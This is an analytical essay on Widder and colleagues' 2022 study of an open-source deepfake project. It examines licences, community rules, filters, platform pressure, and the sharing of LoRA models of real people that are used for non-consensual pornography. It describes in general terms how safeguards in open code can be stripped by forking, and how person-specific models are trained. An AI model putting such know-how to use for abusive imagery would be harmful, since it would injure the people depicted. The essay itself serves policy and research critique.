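# Widder and colleagues' 2022 deepfakes study and the control of harmful use in open-source AI

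## The study and how the developers reasoned

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), by Widder, Nafus and colleagues, is an interview study of people who build, support and use an open-source program for making deepfakes, which are videos that show one person with another person's face. The project's leaders objected to pornography that uses a person's likeness without consent, and had published a statement on the project's front page refusing to support it. Many members also believed they could not stop anyone from using the program to make it. The authors, three at Carnegie Mellon University and one at Intel Labs, wanted to know how people in this position reason about the ethics of their work.

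### Deepfakes, free software and forks

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who on 2 November 2017 opened a forum for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) recount the early history in *The State of Deepfakes*, a report for the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace. Reddit removed the forum after three months, but the user's code remained on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a series of projects were based on it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, most amateur deepfakes in 2019 were made with code from eight GitHub repositories, all versions of the original. People also swap faces for parody, political satire and art.

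Open source means software whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. The older free software movement defends much the same practice on moral grounds, and Widder and colleagues use "open source" for both. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user must have: to run a program, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The list had only the last three around 1990. The movement later added the freedom to run a program and numbered it 0 because it considered that freedom more basic than the others. Users may run the program "as you wish, for any purpose", and the purpose that counts is the user's. The rival definition, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), similarly forbids licences that keep anyone from using a program in a particular field.

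The GNU General Public License, or GPL, turns these freedoms into legal terms. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must give its users the same freedoms, a rule called copyleft. The *GNU General Public License version 3* affirms an "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program" and makes the rights irrevocable for anyone who meets its conditions. A fork is a copy of a project's code that others develop separately. GitHub's *Working with forks* describes it as a new repository that shares code with the "upstream" original. If a project's leaders add something that users dislike, somebody can fork the code and develop a version without it.

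### The project and the interviews

Widder and colleagues chose open source because most writing on AI ethics is written with companies in mind. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which private companies had produced 22.6% and governments 21.4%. A company can often control how its work is used in ways that a volunteer project can't. When Google's employees objected to its work on AI that could help the US military target drone strikes, Google could decline to renew the contract, which was politically hard but procedurally simple. Open-source developers usually have no contract with their users and often don't know who they are.

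Widder and colleagues wanted an extreme case within open source, where people would have had to think about ethics and would have something to say about it. Deepfake software was an obvious candidate, and this project stood out because it had taken a public position. Its first leader had copied the Reddit code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and put it under the GPL. In a statement on the GitHub page, they defend public release for the sake of learning about AI, political commentary and art, and refuse support for non-consensual, illegal or otherwise unethical uses. The project also ran a chat server and a message board, where 500 or more users were often online at once. It had no corporate owner, though it took donations.

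Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography, a widely cited figure. Dedicated deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of the videos, and mainstream pornography sites hosted 802. On the five largest dedicated sites that the researchers analysed, every person whose face appeared was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment.

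The count is stated precisely but is only approximate. On YouTube, the researchers looked only at channels devoted to deepfakes, so they would have missed satirical clips posted elsewhere. They largely skipped the dark web, as Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, and looked little beyond English-language sites. They took professions from Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, which would probably not include a private person whose former partner had made a video of her. These gaps do not make it likely that pornography was a minority of the total. But the figure covers posted videos made with any software and gives no share for any one program.

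The first author approached the project's leaders, who gave permission for the interviews and helped write the invitation. One of them posted it in the chat server. Eleven people were interviewed. All identified as male, most lived in the United States or Europe, and the most common age bracket was 35 to 44. Their median experience was seven years of programming, two years with AI and two years with the project. Some wrote or tested code, some helped users or moderated discussions, and others made deepfakes as a hobby or for a living. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had topics to cover but could follow the conversation. Most were conference calls and lasted about an hour. Two were text chats, for accessibility.

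The authors also observed discussion in the chat rooms and work on GitHub. They analysed the transcripts by inductive coding, drawing their categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. The first author wrote a memo after each interview, and the team compared interviews weekly. When they found a new theme, they revised the categories and went through the transcripts again.

Interviews are a good way to find out which arguments circulate in a project and how its members connect them. Misuse did happen, since a leader mentioned that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses, but eleven interviews cannot show how often. The study also did not compare periods with and without any particular rule, so it cannot show whether the leaders' measures reduced harm. Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews is a limited guide to what they do, and that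 open-source communities differ too much for the findings to apply easily to other projects.

The interviewees were men who had mostly followed the project's rules, and the study included no women whose faces had been used in pornographic deepfakes. The invitation came through leaders who had worked hard to protect the project's reputation, and someone using the program to make pornography of a classmate would have had little reason to respond. Members of a rival project whose GitHub page, according to the leaders, linked directly to a pornography site might have reasoned quite differently.

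### "This genie's out of the bottle"

Many participants pointed out that the original code was already widespread, and concluded that stopping their own work would delay deepfake technology but not prevent it. One said that if the project disappeared tomorrow, other programs would do the same job. Someone had probably used the software in an attempt to influence an election, and a leader reasoned that those people would otherwise have found another program. He also said that deepfakes would have come about "whether or not I participated". Others, one of whom spoke of "the steam engine that is progress", used the same argument against legislation, saying that a ban would drive the activity underground or leave it to countries without one.

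Widder and colleagues see this as an example of what earlier writers called the technological imperative. In an essay on technological determinism, Chandler (1995) describes it as the doctrine that because people can do something, they ought to, must, or inevitably will do it. Those are three different claims, and the doctrine is persuasive largely because people confuse them. Even if somebody will build a thing, that gives no one else a reason to build it. The historian of technology Arnold Pacey, whom Chandler and the study both quote, emphasized the lure of the greatest technical feat currently available. Chandler objects that the imperative "implies a suspension of ethical judgement or social control". He writes that societies can abandon even a system as large as nuclear power "given the political will".

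The nuclear example does not help much here. A power station has an owner and a fixed location, so a government can close it, but deepfake code is stored on many private computers. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that halting it would take agreement among open-source developers, companies and states that do not coordinate with one another.

The case of DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude images from photographs of clothed women, supports the developers' point that makers cannot recall a program once it is out. Ajder and colleagues describe how its makers launched it on 23 June 2019, took the website down within days of a critical article, and announced that the world was not ready for it. The makers' scruples seem to have been shallow, since within a month they had put the app up for sale at $30,000. Other people repackaged the software and spread it through open-source repositories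 and file-sharing sites, and two new paid services offered a supposedly better version.

But the developers were still improving their software, and whether they should continue is a separate question from whether they could withdraw it. Widder makes this point on an Open Source Initiative podcast. He says deepfakes might well improve without a given volunteer, but perhaps not as fast, and open-source projects are usually short of labour. This seems to me the better answer because it accepts most of what the participants believed, including that stopping would cause a delay. A delay would help a person whose face would otherwise have been used in the meantime, although Widder doesn't estimate how long it would be.

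The same community took pride in opening machine learning to people outside universities and large companies. But if a rival program would have supplied the harmful videos anyway, it would also have supplied the satire and the educational uses, so the project deserves no more credit for those than blame for the harmful videos.

### Paint, Photoshop and guns

Some participants held that a tool is neutral and that users are responsible for what they do with it. One said that blaming the project would be like blaming the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive picture. He and others compared the program to Photoshop. One granted that face swapping "has a greater potential to harm people" but still wanted to leave its use to individual conscience. In its public statement, the project said that all technology can be used for good or bad.

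Widder and colleagues counter this by citing the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that designers build "scripts" into objects, which invite some uses and make others harder. His best-known example is the gun. A FutureLearn course text explains that a person is different with a gun in hand, and the gun is different when someone holds it. An angry person who wanted revenge may now set out to kill. In the podcast, Widder says more simply that you can throw a gun like a frisbee, and you can kill someone with a frisbee, but neither works well for that purpose.

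Deepfake tools differ in their range of uses. DeepNude's makers trained it on images of women, and it did not work on images of men, so it had almost no use except the harmful one. Paint is at the other extreme. The program in the study lies somewhere between them, since it can put a face into a film parody as readily as into pornography. The comparison with paint is therefore partly right about the range of possible uses, but it fails as a general excuse because developers decide how much work each use will take.

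One participant independently made nearly the same point as Latour. He said that people who want to make abusive pornography "just want the end result" and take little interest in how the software works. A restriction in the code would stop many of them, even if very good programmers could remove it. The leaders had decided against such restrictions, partly because they feared that users would move to a fork with no ethical rules.

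A developer can support Freedom 0 without believing that tools are neutral, although participants tended to hold both views and saw their licence as ruling out control over use. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, defends Freedom 0 without compromise. In his essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he compares general-purpose software to a pen, whose seller should have no power over what people write. He also tells developers in the essay that they help determine what their software is for when they choose its functions, and that they have no duty to write features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. The GNU Project adds that a program that rejects certain inputs does not violate Freedom 0, because users remain free to change it.

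Widder and colleagues explain why the neutral-tool view comes so easily to programmers with their own distinction between implementation harm and use-based harm. Implementation harm comes from faults in code, algorithm or data, which developers can fix without changing what the software is for. A biased system for predicting who will reoffend is partly an example, and open code helps because outsiders can inspect it. Use-based harm comes from what people do with software that works as intended, such as making abusive videos with a deepfake program, where fixing bugs makes the videos better. Widder and colleagues treat the two kinds of harm as ends of a continuum, since choices about implementation affect which uses are easy.

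### More deepfakes as a remedy

The leaders also argued that deepfakes protect the public by becoming familiar. One called this inoculation, "teaching people not to just blindly believe what they see". Another participant imagined a world in which only a few wealthy experts had Photoshop. He argued that people there would rarely question a doctored photograph because they would hardly ever have seen one. By his reasoning, keeping deepfakes "locked away would do more harm than good".

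This argument is plausible as a point about deception, but viewers' scepticism does much less to help the women in the videos. The dedicated sites that Ajder and colleagues studied carried only fakes, so visitors had every reason to know the videos weren't real, yet the sites still drew a large audience. Widder and colleagues cite research in which victims of deepfake pornography suffered anxiety, illness and job loss. Some of that harm may come from viewers who believe the videos, but the women are humiliated even when viewers know the videos are fake.

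Participants disagreed about what caused the harm. Many spoke of consent almost reverently. Others thought it was acceptable to make pornography of a person without her consent as long as nobody shared it, because they thought most of the harm came from her finding out or from other people seeing it.

There is also evidence that familiarity with deepfakes can make people doubt real videos. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months, and the government released a New Year's address to quiet rumours about his health. He looked odd in it, and many people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's appearance as a sign that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysis found no trace of manipulation, and the government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.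 Ajder and colleagues, whose company advised on the case, present it as an example of the harm that awareness of deepfakes can do on its own. The rumours predated the video, so deepfakes can hardly have caused the crisis by themselves. Still, people who had learned that videos can be faked, as the project's leaders wanted them to, wrongly concluded that this one was.

### Poor quality as protection

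Other participants took comfort in how bad most deepfakes were. One said he had never seen one "realistic enough to pose any sort of ethical issue". Another had put President Biden's face on a singer from an internet meme, with middling results, and doubted that anyone with a political agenda would take more trouble than he had. A leader thought that low quality helped label deepfakes as fake. Others expected convincing homemade fakes to stay rare because the hardware was expensive and the work took skill.

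This was a fair description of the technology a few years earlier. Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfake videos could not yet fool most people, though he expected them to improve. IEEE Spectrum reported that the code was hard for an average person to use and that most available apps and services needed around 250 images of the target. Face swaps convinced few viewers, except perhaps viewers of pornography, who were willing to suspend disbelief.

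That exception covers most of the deepfakes Deeptrace had counted. Another reason difficulty was a weak barrier is that people who could not run the software could pay someone who could. Ajder and colleagues found online services selling custom deepfake videos for as little as $2.99. Widder and colleagues add that the argument relies on the assumption that people with skill and expensive equipment also have scruples, and nothing in the interviews supports that.

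The project's aims also conflicted with the belief that the program's limitations protected against misuse. A minor contributor guessed that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions, but one developer said he wanted to take an impenetrable field and "make it as accessible as possible for people". The leaders were also working to improve realism, so any protection that members saw in the program's poor quality would weaken if that work succeeded.

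One participant worried that computers would improve until everyone could make deepfakes on a phone, and said it would be "scary if video evidence would never be trustable anymore". Tools that need only a single photograph have since removed much of the difficulty that the others were counting on.

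## Licences as a restraint on use

### Why the project could not take the GPL back

By default, copyright stops people from copying or changing a program that somebody else wrote. A licence gives them permission, on the author's conditions. The GPL's copyleft rule forbids anyone who distributes a changed version from adding restrictions. A clause against pornography would be a restriction, so a contributor cannot simply put one in the next version.

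The copyright owners could still agree on different terms for future versions. But in a volunteer project, contributors normally own the code they wrote and license it to the project under the GPL. Leaders who wanted new terms would have to get permission from all of them or replace their code. Many past contributors to the deepfake project were anonymous, so Widder and colleagues call the choice of the GPL effectively irreversible. Even if everyone agreed, people who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it under the old terms.

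Members roughly understood this. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said, adding that anything that touches GPL code becomes GPL code. That is an exaggeration, since the duty applies only when somebody distributes a modified version. Another contributor thought the project would have to rewrite everything from scratch "to make it closed source". He seems not to have considered a licence that keeps the code public but forbids certain uses, and Widder and colleagues report that nobody in the community seriously considered one. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project" because fewer people would offer free help. This practical objection is probably sound for a project that runs on volunteers.

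One leader complained, as if it were a fact about open source, that free software carries no restrictions and that "we can't do anything about that". He had helped to choose the GPL, as the study points out, so he was describing the result of his own decision. The current leaders had rewritten the code before they applied the licence, so they probably needed far fewer people's consent then than they would later.

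Widder and colleagues argue that Freedom 0 had become a norm that members did not question. GitHub encourages this by listing only licences that protect Freedom 0 in its guide to choosing a licence, and by warning that "businesses and savvy developers won't touch a project without this protection". Companies that sell closed software often write their own terms because they worry about liability or regulation, so their developers can see more easily that a licence is a choice.

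### Ethical source licences

An ethical source licence usually leaves the code open to read and change but forbids uses that its authors consider harmful. The authors can in principle sue anyone who uses the program for a forbidden purpose. Some of these licences forbid human rights violations, while others exclude fossil fuel extraction or companies that overwork developers in breach of labour law. None of them is an open-source licence under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

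The project that Widder and colleagues studied never adopted an ethical source licence, so their interviews cannot show what would have happened if it had. In an appendix, they propose that researchers study the adoption and wider effects of these licences, and that platforms such as GitHub tell developers about them.

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, rejects even a licence term that forbids torture, arguing that nobody could enforce it. Stallman reasons that licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence. The foundation also worries about what would happen if such terms did work. Widder illustrates this worry in Stack Overflow's August 2022 article *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* with the example of developers who might want to forbid use in meat production or in war. Users would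 face so many different bans that they could not practically comply with them all, and they would turn to proprietary software instead. The Open Source Initiative accepts that having no bans allows harmful use: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

Conflicting bans would be most serious for libraries, because a large program may contain hundreds of them, each with its own licence. They would matter less for a finished program like a face swapper, whose users would mainly have to read one licence. The clause would still be hard to draft, since members of the deepfake project disagreed about pornography that people made but kept private, and might not have agreed on what to forbid.

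Restrictions on use might also be enforceable, at least for code. *Stronger Together*, by Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), describes how courts have upheld ordinary open-source licences. German courts and a US appeals court have treated a breach as copyright infringement, while in France a claimant has to choose between a copyright claim and a contract claim. These disputes concerned the usual duties of people who share code, and a court might be less willing to enforce a ban on a particular use. But a developer who wrote such a ban could at least rely on copyright in code, which courts recognise.

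Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source movement, thinks developers should have a say in how their work is used. Open-source developers usually measure success by how many people adopt a project, and above all by whether large technology companies do. Ehmke told Widder that ethical source developers care more about a technology's effect on people, and so might accept fewer users. In the abstract of *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, a talk on the deepfake study, Ehmke lists Freedom 0 among the arguments developers used to deny responsibility, and asks whether these are "comforting fictions".

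Ehmke argues that companies have lawyers who read licences, even if anonymous users may not care about them, and suggests that corporate misuse may be the more pressing problem. In Widder's experience, lawyers at technology companies do care about licences. He accepts that the anonymous users of the deepfake program might have made the same pornography under any licence. But he compares licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack and specialists deal first with the most harmful and likely ones. A licence might make some harmful uses "less likely, less convenient, or more costly".

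This is a sensible defence of ethical source licences in general, but it applies poorly to the harm in the study. The users who worried the project's leaders were mostly individuals with no lawyers and no public name. The cheap services that sold custom deepfakes are also unlikely to have had compliance departments. A ban would have had more effect on film studios or advertising firms, but they had other reasons not to make pornography of people without their consent.

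### Use restrictions on AI models

AI developers have tried use restrictions on a much larger scale. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences as a "legally enforceable" way to promote responsible use of such systems. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence. The licence forbids, among other things, using the model to break the law or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with similar terms.

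The OpenRAIL variant lets anyone use and share a model subject to these restrictions. Anyone who passes on the model or a derived version must include at least the same restrictions. Pistilli and colleagues hope that repeating the clauses will turn them into community norms. The GPL uses a similar method to pass on freedoms rather than restrictions.

These licences appeal to developers who would otherwise have to choose between releasing a model without conditions and keeping it private. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed four people who had adopted one, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it would be used. They also counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed repositories in September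 2022 and 24%, or 41,700 repositories, in January 2024. Text-to-image models were the most common type, largely because of Stable Diffusion. People who share a modified version of Stable Diffusion are supposed to keep its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 repositories may have a RAIL licence only because one company chose it for the original model.

The share has since fallen. In a follow-up study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. If those are percentages of the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, the number of restricted models had grown to about 79,000, but the rest of the site had grown faster. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and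 colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among the 500 models most downloaded in January 2026, with a use policy for 21.2% and a permissive licence, meaning one with few conditions, for 61.4%.

Developers also change their minds about restricting use. Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested. They also ran a public tool for generating licences that restrict use, and people made 308 with it in 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, so at least some programmers want the kind of restriction that the deepfake project never considered.

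### What happens to the clauses downstream

A restriction is unlikely to work if it disappears when somebody builds on the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into about 136,000 GitHub repositories that used the models. Where a model had a licence written for machine learning, usually with use restrictions, only 0.4% of the repositories kept a licence of that type. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of all links between a model and a repository involved a licence conflict. In most of these conflicts, a repository with a permissive licence used a restricted model.

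The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules applied. When the researchers used the European Union's compatibility table, which was not designed for restrictions of this kind, the figure was 3.2%. They identified a model's use by looking for Python code that loads it by name, but a repository with such code may not contain the model. Anyone who runs the code may have to download the model from Hugging Face, where its original terms still apply. A missing licence in the repository is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions have lapsed, and no evidence that anybody used the model for harm.

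The duty to pass on restrictions applies more directly when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million models on Hugging Face and finds that when a licence changes between a model and its descendants, it tends to go from restrictive to permissive. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

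Carelessness may explain part of this. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Even so, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75% of applications kept the notices of models that had properly supplied them. Developers who lose notices that are easy to keep are unlikely to be dropping use restrictions out of principle.

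If the clause survives, the licensor still has to find out that someone has broken it. Existing software can detect a particular piece of licensed code in a program, but is much less able to detect what people do with the program. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, say tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". They suggest watermarks in a model's output and a public channel for complaints. A watermark might connect an abusive image with a model, but the developer would still have to find the person who made the image.

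### Whether a court would enforce them

Model developers may also have a weaker legal position than programmers. A licence normally relies on copyright, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights. Weights are numbers that a training process produces, and a US court might see them as purely functional. If nobody owns them, there may be nothing to license. A company could claim breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect.

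Chae and colleagues add that US courts are sceptical of terms that a user could have reached only by following a link. Some companies also undermine their own rules. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models sampled. But it releases most of them under the Apache licence, which grants broad rights without restricting use. The models' documentation does not mention the policy.

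According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had gone to court to enforce its terms by December 2024, although some had suspended accounts. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case, because the terms of such image generators almost always prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery and many people were using Stable Diffusion to make it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such imagery, but the case was brought under California business law and did not depend on the developers' licences. Henderson and Lemley would have legislators decide which uses are wrong, partly because companies also use their terms to hinder research and competition.

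The clauses may have an effect despite the lack of lawsuits. If Ehmke is right about corporate lawyers, some companies will have dropped a project after reading a licence, and this would not appear in court records or in counts of licences and licence conflicts.

### Ten video models

Comparing what people do with restricted and unrestricted models comes closer to showing whether licences restrain use. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied ten popular families of open-weight video models and checked whether each licence mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery. Five licences prohibited it (Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera and Cosmos), and the other five did not mention it (Wan 2.x, LTX-Video, SeedVR2, CogVideoX and Mochi 1).

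The researchers also compared each model's share of sexual material with its share of other material on Reddit and on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. They describe four models as disproportionately used for sexual content. Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo were among the five models with a clause, and Wan 2.x and LTX-Video were among the five without one. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections forbidding non-consensual imagery. On Reddit, the model accounted for about 46% of search results in the sexual forums and 24% in the others.

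So a clause does not keep a model from becoming popular for sexual content. It could still have reduced abuse, but ten models are too few to tell. If the result for one model had been different, the rate in its group would have changed by 20 percentage points. The models also differ in realism, training data and ease of use, any of which could matter far more than a licence clause. A company may also add the clause because it expects its model to be used this way, which would make clauses look useless or harmful even if they helped a little.

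The measure is also much broader than the prohibition. Sexual content includes videos of invented people and of consenting adults, and a clause against non-consensual imagery forbids neither. Such a clause could have deterred some people from making videos of a classmate while leaving the total amount of sexual content almost unchanged. A better test would compare versions of the same model that differed only in their licence, and count videos of real people made without their consent.

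## Community rules, filters and hosting platforms

### Refusing to help

The leaders of the deepfake project could not change what the GPL allowed people to do with the program, but they controlled the places where people talked about it. GitHub, the chat server and the message board all had a "Safe For Work" rule, which covered consensual pornography too. A welcome notice on the chat server warned that moderators would immediately ban anyone who discussed sexual content. One leader told Widder and colleagues that he had no objection to pornography itself. But he couldn't tell from a request for help whether the person in the pictures was the user's willing wife or a neighbour's child, and he wasn't going to spend time finding out.

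The main sanction was to withhold help. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," a leader said. The leaders also expelled people who asked for help with forbidden videos, often after discussing the case in private. Some members saw refusal as a choice about how to spend their unpaid time, and felt no obligation to teach strangers how to put an actress's face into pornography. Refusing help is compatible with Freedom 0, which does not entitle users to assistance. The anthropologist Chris Kelty calls this a "punt to culture", meaning that developers try persuasion where licences and code give them no control.

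Refusing to help users matters more when the program is harder to use. At the time of the interviews, users had to do a lot by hand and set up the software environment themselves, so expert advice was valuable. But the leaders were also trying to make the program easier to use, which would reduce the need for their help. The rule also affected only people who revealed what they were doing, and the same leader said of those making such videos that "they're not going to tell us".

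One leader said that crash reports occasionally showed him that someone was using the program for pornography, and that he tried not to read that part. He granted that one could argue he should ban such people as soon as he saw them, but he kept using the reports because they helped him improve the software. A ban would not have stopped anyone from running the program, and a log might not show whether the person in the video had consented. Still, he had evidence that people might be breaking the project's central rule, and the improvements he made using the reports helped those people too.

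Widder and colleagues write that the community's efforts "are having clear effects". They cite users' belief that the developers were probably doing all they could, and the fact that the users they interviewed took the rules seriously. This is evidence about attitudes and does not show that fewer people made abusive videos. Someone could have got a rough measure by counting the pornographic crash reports before and after the leaders published their statement. However, crashes are an unrepresentative sample of use, and counting them would have raised privacy questions.

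Some members worried about users who never visited the forums and might not think about the people in their videos. Widder and colleagues suggest teaching users how misuse affects people personally, which has had some success in other settings. A warning inside the program would at least reach people who never ask for help.

### Filters and forks

The leaders had discussed two changes to the program itself. One was a filter that would use image recognition to block pornography. The other was a watermark, visible or encoded in the file, that would identify a video as a deepfake. A watermark could prevent some deception but would do little about pornography.

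Many participants saw "no point" in such restrictions, because anyone could read the source code and "just rip it out again". Others objected on principle and said that forcing a restriction on people would require the developers to "actively invade our user systems". One leader said that adding a filter would be "kind of shooting yourself in the foot", because somebody would fork the code and everyone would move to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines and no moderators.

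The participant who thought that most abusers only wanted the end result disagreed, because he believed only very good programmers could remove a filter. He was probably right about the skill required, but one good programmer can publish a copy without the filter for everyone else to use, so it also matters how many people would find that copy.

The number of people a filter stops depends heavily on how many find a copy of the program without it, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make abusive videos with the program, and 900 of them lack the skill to remove the filter. If half of the 900 find a copy without the filter, it stops 450 people. If 95% find one, it stops only 45. Skill makes less difference over a plausible range. If 500 people rather than 900 lacked the skill, the filter would stop 250 in the first case and 25 in the second.

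The interviews don't show which of these numbers is right, but the supply of other tools suggests that the lower ones are more realistic today. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skill make fake intimate images within minutes. Someone blocked by a filter may be able to use one of these instead of an altered copy of the same program.

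Widder and colleagues would still think it worthwhile to stop the 45 people. They think participants took technical controls too literally, dismissing a filter if it would not make abuse impossible. A restriction that takes time and skill to get around makes the restricted use less likely and can also establish a norm. Widder makes the same case for partial prevention through licences, but it is stronger for filters because they act on anonymous users who would never read a licence. Stopping 45 people could also protect more than 45 women, since one person can make videos of several.

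A filter would also sometimes block legitimate work, and somebody would have to maintain it. The forks the leader warned about would be a more serious problem, but only if the project's rules had been restraining the people who left. Someone who was already making pornography quietly, without asking for help, would behave no worse on a fork. The warning is more convincing if ordinary users and developers left too, because they might build a large community around the unfiltered version and improve it. Widder and colleagues recommend research on how long such restrictions last and what effects they have.

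Users can't remove a filter from software that runs on someone else's computer, because they never receive the code. One participant pointed out that some deepfake apps process users' photographs on a server and can filter out nude pictures there. Civitai's own image generator also ran remotely, with a company called OctoML producing the images on rented servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that a filter appeared on the service after the outlet's investigation. A message on Civitai's Discord server called the filter "very conservative" and warned that it would probably block perfectly safe images.

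### Pressure from Google, GitHub and Discord

One leader said the project's leaders made their public statement because they "just all happened to be in the same place" on ethics. Another said it was a response to trouble with platforms. After media coverage associated the project with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login wall, and Discord, which hosted its chat server, banned some members. GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login wall. A leader adopted one and worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads.

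Both explanations may be true. The pressure led volunteers who had no employer to discipline them to write rules and carry out a clean-up, which is more than anyone achieved through the licence. It was less clearly aimed at what people did with the program. One leader told the interviewer that he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone used the project for something he disagreed with, but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. A developer with that concern has more reason to keep abuse off the project's public pages than to prevent abuse that nobody will connect with the project.

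The leaders also thought the platforms had treated them unfairly. They said a rival project's GitHub page linked directly to a pornography site, yet the rival had apparently not faced the same restrictions. This is a competitor's account, but Widder and colleagues also doubt that the project they studied had broken GitHub's content rules. If the leaders were right, the platforms restricted the project that attracted press attention but not one that openly catered to pornography. Widder and colleagues recommend that platforms publish policies on downstream use and enforce them consistently.

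Some participants expected removal to backfire. One recalled that copies of a project used by music pirates spread widely after GitHub took it down. Another said that if GitHub deleted the deepfake code, people would still have it on their computers and it would be easy to find on the dark web. The code would almost certainly survive, but a person has to know that a copy exists and where to look for it, and a search engine or a large code-sharing site makes that much easier. Platforms therefore have some influence over the share of people who find an unrestricted tool, which was the number that mattered most in the illustration.

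### Models of particular people

Since the interviews, people have begun to share models that generate images of a specific person. They usually make these models by fine-tuning an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which means training it further on pictures of that person. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. Anyone who downloads the result can use it without doing the training.

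Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers found the Civitai models by collecting every one that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", but the subjects also included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers examined 2,000 of these models in detail, and 96% depicted women. Training a LoRA could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

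These figures don't show how many abusive images people made. Some people will have used the models for parody or fan art, and one person may have downloaded dozens of them. But a single downloaded model can produce any number of images, and the researchers could not count models that people exchanged privately. Civitai already prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people, though it continued to distribute models that could make them. The ban gave uploaders a reason not to advertise that purpose, but Hawkins and colleagues looked for indirect signs, such as the tag "sexy", and found that many uploaders signalled it anyway.

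In May 2025 Civitai banned the models too, under pressure from payment processors. These companies have much more leverage over a business that needs to take money from customers than over volunteers who give code away. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

This looks like the displacement the deepfake developers had predicted, but it was incomplete. If the 5,000 came from the collection Hawkins and colleagues had counted, only about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have been re-uploaded to other sites, and the people who re-uploaded models may have chosen the most popular ones. Hugging Face also lacked the detailed tags that made it easy to browse for celebrities on Civitai. Download figures from before and after the ban would be a much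 better test of whether fewer people obtained the models.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made "without explicit consent", but enforcement has been uneven, and not only for sexual material. Hugging Face removed models that made China's president sing but not those of the US president, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, which reports on research by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale into how AI platforms moderate uploads. Uploaders have also adapted. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people, and that their sample pictures now implied a sexual use without showing it, probably to avoid moderators' attention.

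### Image tools on Hugging Face

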